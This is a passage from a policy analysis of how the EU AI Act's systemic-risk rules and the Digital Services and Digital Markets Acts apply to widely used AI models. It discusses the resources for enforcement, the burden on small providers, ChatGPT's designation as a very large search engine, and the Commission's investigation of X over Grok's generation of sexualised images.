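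The third caution, limited capacity, is the hardest to dismiss. The AI Office would need experts on social effects as well as on weapons and cyberattacks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act overall. Uuk reports that the Commission was still being criticised in October 2026 for the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Some bias tests take little work to automate, but investigating how a model affects millions of people takes a lot, and the same small team would have to choose between that and overseeing frontier models.

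### The cost to smaller providers

Most of the effort would go into assessing dangers that a modest model is unlikely to present. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. A small team that tested for the four specified risks one after another would need 80 business days, or about 16 weeks, before it could start on bias. The evaluators also need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years of experience, and enough computing power and engineering support.

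Another burden is that providers must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risks. These rules are complicated enough that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for the measure that defines these roles.

The Code lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", write less detailed Model Reports, assign oversight to one board member, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations. These allowances mostly reduce paperwork, and a small company would still have to evaluate its model for all four specified risks.

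Large fines are a further concern. The maximum is never below €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of that. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* lists capped fines for eligible small mid-caps among the changes made in 2026, but the Act's lower cap for smaller companies is in Article 99. Fines on model providers fall under Article 101, so the lower cap probably would not help them. The Commission must still keep any fine proportionate.

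### Proposals for change

The Act combines the questions of which risks are systemic and which models the duties should apply to. Hacker and colleagues propose separating them. Their definition of systemic risk would cover serious harm that can spread at scale, whether or not it came from an advanced model. They would also remove the requirement of an impact on the Union market. Until that requirement is removed, they want guidelines or a new recital to make clear that this impact includes effects on fundamental rights.

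The legislators could then limit the duties to some of the models that present systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues suggest thresholds for training compute, capability, release date or provider size. These would be practical choices to spare small companies, give providers certainty or concentrate enforcement, and would not imply that other models are safe. This approach would resolve the contradiction between Article 3(65) and recital 111. It would not by itself extend the duties to popular models, because the suggested thresholds do not include user numbers, though the list is open-ended.

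Company size is a poor measure of reach. Röttger and colleagues rejected employee numbers and revenue as the basis for their reporting duty because a small company may serve many users. An exemption for small providers could leave a very popular model without any duties. Reach should determine whether a provider has duties, with company size determining how much detail it must supply. The Code already treats smaller companies in a similar way.

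Lighter duties designed for reach could draw on existing measures. The provider of a popular model could test for bias and errors in the model's answers to ordinary requests, repeat the tests after each update, monitor complaints, and warn companies that build on the model about known faults. Röttger and colleagues' monthly user counts would show when the duties began and ended. The provider would not need to test for CBRN risks or protect the model from theft, but it should still protect the model from tampering. Röttger and colleagues argue that risks from reach require different methods from frontier risks, but they do not design a separate set of duties.

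The AI Office could encourage some of this now, because the Code already requires assessments to be proportionate to the risk. But creating a separate class of popular models with lighter duties would require amending the Act. Article 55 applies in full to every designated model, and its duties concern only systemic risks as the Act defines them.

By contrast, the Code's chairs, in their statement on the Future of Life Institute page, ask the Commission to declare that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier, update the compute threshold, and let providers contest their classification quickly. They also recommend reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Such a review could add a requirement to monitor bias, but that requirement would be less likely to apply to a model below the frontier if the Commission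 granted the chairs' other requests.

In 2026, legislators made two changes that address some harms from ordinary models without using the systemic-risk class. As ERTICO explains, the Digital Omnibus lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This removes an obstacle to bias testing but does not require it. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans generative AI intended or used to make sexually explicit material without the consent of the people shown, or material depicting child sexual abuse. Hacker and colleagues cite "nudification" by image models below the frontier as evidence that such models can cause severe harm. The ban addresses that harm regardless of the model's capability or number of users.

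The Commission does not appear to have proposed any change to the role of reach in 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum in November, the AI Office reviewed technological developments under three headings: capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research and development.

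## Do EU platform laws already cover widely used AI services?

The EU already regulates some AI services by how many people use them. The Digital Services Act places systemic-risk duties on very large services, whatever technology they run on, and the Digital Markets Act limits the conduct of large companies that act as intermediaries between businesses and their customers. If these laws dealt with the harms of most widely used models, the Commission would have little reason to designate a model as a systemic risk because of its reach.

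### Duties by size under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers intermediaries, which carry, store or help people find information that others supply. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and very large online search engines. An online platform, such as a social network, stores what its users post and spreads it to the public, while an online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission designates either one as very large when it has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the Union, about a tenth of the population.

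Under Article 34, the company behind a designated service must assess its systemic risks every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The law lists four areas:

- the spread of illegal content;
- fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and media pluralism;
- civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

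The company must then reduce the risks it finds (Article 35), pay for a yearly independent audit (Article 37), publish an archive of its advertisements (Article 39) and give researchers access to data (Article 40).

None of this depends on how advanced the service is. The legislators reasoned in recital 76 that once a service reaches a significant share of the population, its risks can have a disproportionate impact on the Union. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, justified the latest designations the same way, citing the services' "large impact on our citizens and society" (quoted in Hajdari).

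The law also requires the Commission to end a designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* gives the example of Stripchat, which lost its designation in May 2025 and whose extra duties ended four months later. The AI Act has no such rule for models that lose users.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Digital Services Act (DSA) identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, though they also report criticism that the DSA never defines systemic risk and that its open-ended list of risks leaves the term's meaning to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. For a popular model of modest ability, however, the list has a great advantage over Article 3(65) of the AI Act, because nobody has to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Stereotypes fall under non-discrimination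 and a political slant under civic discourse, even if more capable models have the same faults.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the Union, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*. The figure rose to 159.1 million and then to about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That deadline is about 15 months after OpenAI reported the 120.4 million figure, which was already well above the designation threshold.

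The delay arose partly because chatbots are hard to fit into categories written for other services. The Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers queries, including by searching the web. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source explains that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The classification therefore depends on the product built around a model rather than on the model itself.

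It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions, but they compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must assess under Article 34. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) reports that the designations also give the Commission power to investigate such systems.

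Whether the designation covers chat without search affects which harms of wide use OpenAI would have to assess. Wrong answers about the news often involve a search, so they are probably covered either way. But political persuasion can happen in a conversation that uses no outside source. If the designation excludes such conversations, OpenAI would not have to assess much of the influence that Röttger and colleagues worry about.

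Coverage is wide if it includes the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that OpenAI would have to consider how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, how that affects publishers, and how its new advertising system works. Outside researchers could check the results. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its right to data to investigate whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. OpenAI could not avoid these duties by moving free users to a smaller model, because the designation applies to the service.

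A popular chatbot can still fall entirely outside the law. A companion app that does not search the web or publish what its users write is probably neither a search engine nor an online platform, so these duties would not apply to it even if it had 100 million users.

### AI assistants under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act is instead meant to protect competition. A company designated as a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from different services without consent or favour its own products in search rankings. It must give businesses the data that their customers generate on its platform, and if it has a search engine, it must share some search data with rivals on fair terms. An assistant that gave biased or false answers could still comply with all these duties.

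The Digital Markets Act applies only to listed types of "core platform service". The list includes search engines and virtual assistants but not generative AI. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. An assistant that books a hotel through another company's service could meet this definition, but a chatbot that only writes text would not.

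Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched", now that the Commission treats it as a search engine. The Digital Markets Act's test for gatekeepers is harder to meet than the test in the Digital Services Act. To be presumed a gatekeeper, a company must be very large by turnover or market value, and its service must have met both of the Digital Markets Act's user thresholds in each of the last three financial years. The three-year condition is probably an obstacle for now, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT search only in late 2024. The Commission could designate OpenAI sooner, but only after a market investigation.

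AI companies can also benefit from the Digital Markets Act. Search Engine Journal reports that, since a decision in July 2026, a chatbot that can search the web may be entitled to some of Google's search data if it counts as a search engine under the Act. The Act therefore deals with part of the concern about market power that led small technology firms to ask for user thresholds in 2023. It does almost nothing about the harms to public debate and fundamental rights that a reach test for models would be meant to address.

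### Grok on X

The clearest example of harm from a model built into a large platform is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give Grok a photo of a real person and a short instruction, and it would generate an image of that person undressed. The German broadcaster DW put the total at three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, and The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material.

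The model made the images, but X gave people a place to request them and an audience. The same image generator on a little-known website could have produced the same images, but few people would have seen them. Hacker and colleagues therefore call Grok a nearly perfect example of a systemic risk from combining a model with a platform.

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also investigating whether X should have sent it a separate risk report before launching those functions. The Commission did not need to know how much compute went into Grok, or whether its image generator was better than others.

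X had published three yearly risk reports, but Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between the two services and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. The law relies on companies to assess themselves, so it works poorly if they can leave out the riskiest part of their service.

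The Commission does not appear to have published any findings against Grok by early December 2026, more than ten months after it opened the case. Its €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned other matters, mainly the blue checkmarks on users' accounts. X is contesting that fine in the EU's General Court with the support of the United States government (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

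On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta may still reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The case shows that the Commission will examine the quality of a company's risk assessment as well as its existence, but that this takes years.

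### The presumption in recital 118

Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses models embedded in services designated under the Digital Services Act. It states that these models are subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules, and that the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act should therefore be presumed fulfilled unless significant systemic risks not covered by the Digital Services Act emerge and are identified in the models.

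This exception may be important for a frontier model. The Digital Services Act mentions public security, but a yearly report on a search engine is unlikely to include a thorough test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or evade human control. A popular model below the frontier is more likely to produce stereotypes, errors and political slant, which the Digital Services Act covers. The presumption is therefore strongest for the models that the Commission would want to designate for their reach. If nearly all of a model's users reached it through ChatGPT, designating it under the AI Act might give OpenAI few new duties.

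The presumption appears only in a recital, not in any article. The word "corresponding" suggests that the presumption covers risk assessment and mitigation but not duties without a close equivalent in the Digital Services Act, such as protecting a model from theft. It also applies only to the extent that the model is embedded in the designated service, so it should not excuse a provider from assessing the same model when the provider sells access to other companies.

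The recital also does not cover cases where the platform and the model's provider are different companies. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, began in 2023 on technology from OpenAI. The duties under the Digital Services Act fall on Snapchat's owner, which may know little about how OpenAI trained the model. It would be odd if the owner's report fulfilled OpenAI's duties, but the recital does not clearly exclude this.

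### Supervision after the 2026 amendments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 rewrote Article 75(1) of the AI Act, which determines who supervises certain AI systems. Previously, the AI Office had powers over a system built on a general-purpose model when the same provider had developed both. Its competence is now exclusive, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement, and extends to cases where different companies in the same group developed the system and the model.

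The legislators also added a second category, which covers every AI system that is a very large online platform or search engine, or is integrated into one. The first category already covered ChatGPT, since OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models. The second matters most when a platform adds an assistant built on another company's model, because national authorities would otherwise have supervised that assistant. Companies that only use such a system remain under national supervision, unless they belong to the same group as its provider.

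Recital 32 of the regulation gives as the reason these services' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". Reach therefore already has a legal effect under the AI Act without any test of capability, but it only determines which authority supervises a system and does not place any model in the systemic-risk class.

The same recital makes the assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for examining these systems. This resembles the presumption in recital 118, but the AI Office expressly keeps its power to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and both must take account of fines already imposed for the same conduct.

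Under the recital, the authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI told the Commission in a Digital Services Act case how many people used each of its models, the AI Office might have to request those numbers again under the AI Act before relying on them to consider a designation.

### Uses that platform law misses

The Digital Services Act counts users per service, not across all the services that use the same model. Suppose 60 apps run on the same small model and each has a million different monthly users in the Union. The model reaches 60 million people, but each app is far below the 45 million users needed for designation. Most of the apps would probably be ineligible anyway because they are not online platforms or search engines.

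Use inside companies is harder still to bring within the law. When an employer sends job applications to a model through an API, the model neither spreads content to the public nor searches the web. The applicants do not count as recipients of a platform because they do not use one. Yet the hiring example showed that, of the effects of wide use, a model fault that affects many employers comes closest to being systemic.

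Open-weight models raise a similar problem. A company that runs one on its own servers may have only a few thousand users, and the developer who published the weights may have no service in the EU to designate. The site that hosts the weights could qualify as an online platform if enough people visited it, but its duties would cover the site and not what people later did with the files.

The fourth gap affects even the largest services. If a designated platform uses another company's model, the Commission can require the platform to filter the model's answers, change its instructions or stop offering the assistant, but it cannot use the Digital Services Act to make the developer retrain the model. A fault in the model would then persist in every other product built on it. Grok was an easier case because the companies behind the platform and the model were under common control.

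Other parts of the AI Act fill some of these gaps. Its rules for high-risk systems will cover recruitment software from 2 December 2027, regardless of how many people use it. They will require each provider to examine its own product, but not to check whether hundreds of employers reject the same applicants.

The new ban on systems for making non-consensual intimate images is another example. It applies regardless of how many users a product has. It covers products intended for this purpose, as well as products where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The second case is close to what happened with Grok.

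### Whether the gaps justify a reach test for models

One argument for leaving the gaps alone is that use is concentrated. Röttger and colleagues expect a few companies to serve most people, and the biggest consumer services are most likely to pass 45 million users. The designated services already include ChatGPT, as well as Google Search, Facebook, Instagram and X, which all have AI features. A reach test would then mainly affect smaller services, imposing duties designed for frontier models on companies less able to meet them. Hacker and colleagues also cite concerns that overlapping regimes could produce duplicate or conflicting risk assessments. Vergnolle also questions whether adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones, although she was writing about the image ban, not reach.

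The opposing argument is that adding up users is only part of the problem, because app owners cannot correct a fault in the underlying model. Sixty small apps with the same fault may affect as many people as one large platform, but each owner sees only its own app's complaints. The model's developer could correct the fault once for everyone, but only a legal duty would reliably make it do so, and the basic duties for general-purpose models do not include looking for such faults. Grok also shows that platform law can cover a service without protecting people, since X was under the strictest duties throughout.

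This last point is weaker than it looks, because designation under the AI Act also relies on companies to assess their own risks and on the Commission to check them, so it could fail in the same way. A provider that left bias out of its assessment would have a better excuse under the AI Act, because it could argue that bias is not a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

Platform law already achieves most of what a reach test could for consumer chatbots, provided the Commission treats ordinary chat as part of the designated service. If a court excluded ordinary chat, tens of millions of people could be using a model in a way no systemic-risk assessment covered, and the case for a separate test would be much stronger.

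The platform laws do not adequately cover models that many organisations use internally, out of public view, but counting users would not fix this. Neither the platform laws nor Annex XIII requires information on how many employers, banks or public bodies rely on the same model for the same decision.
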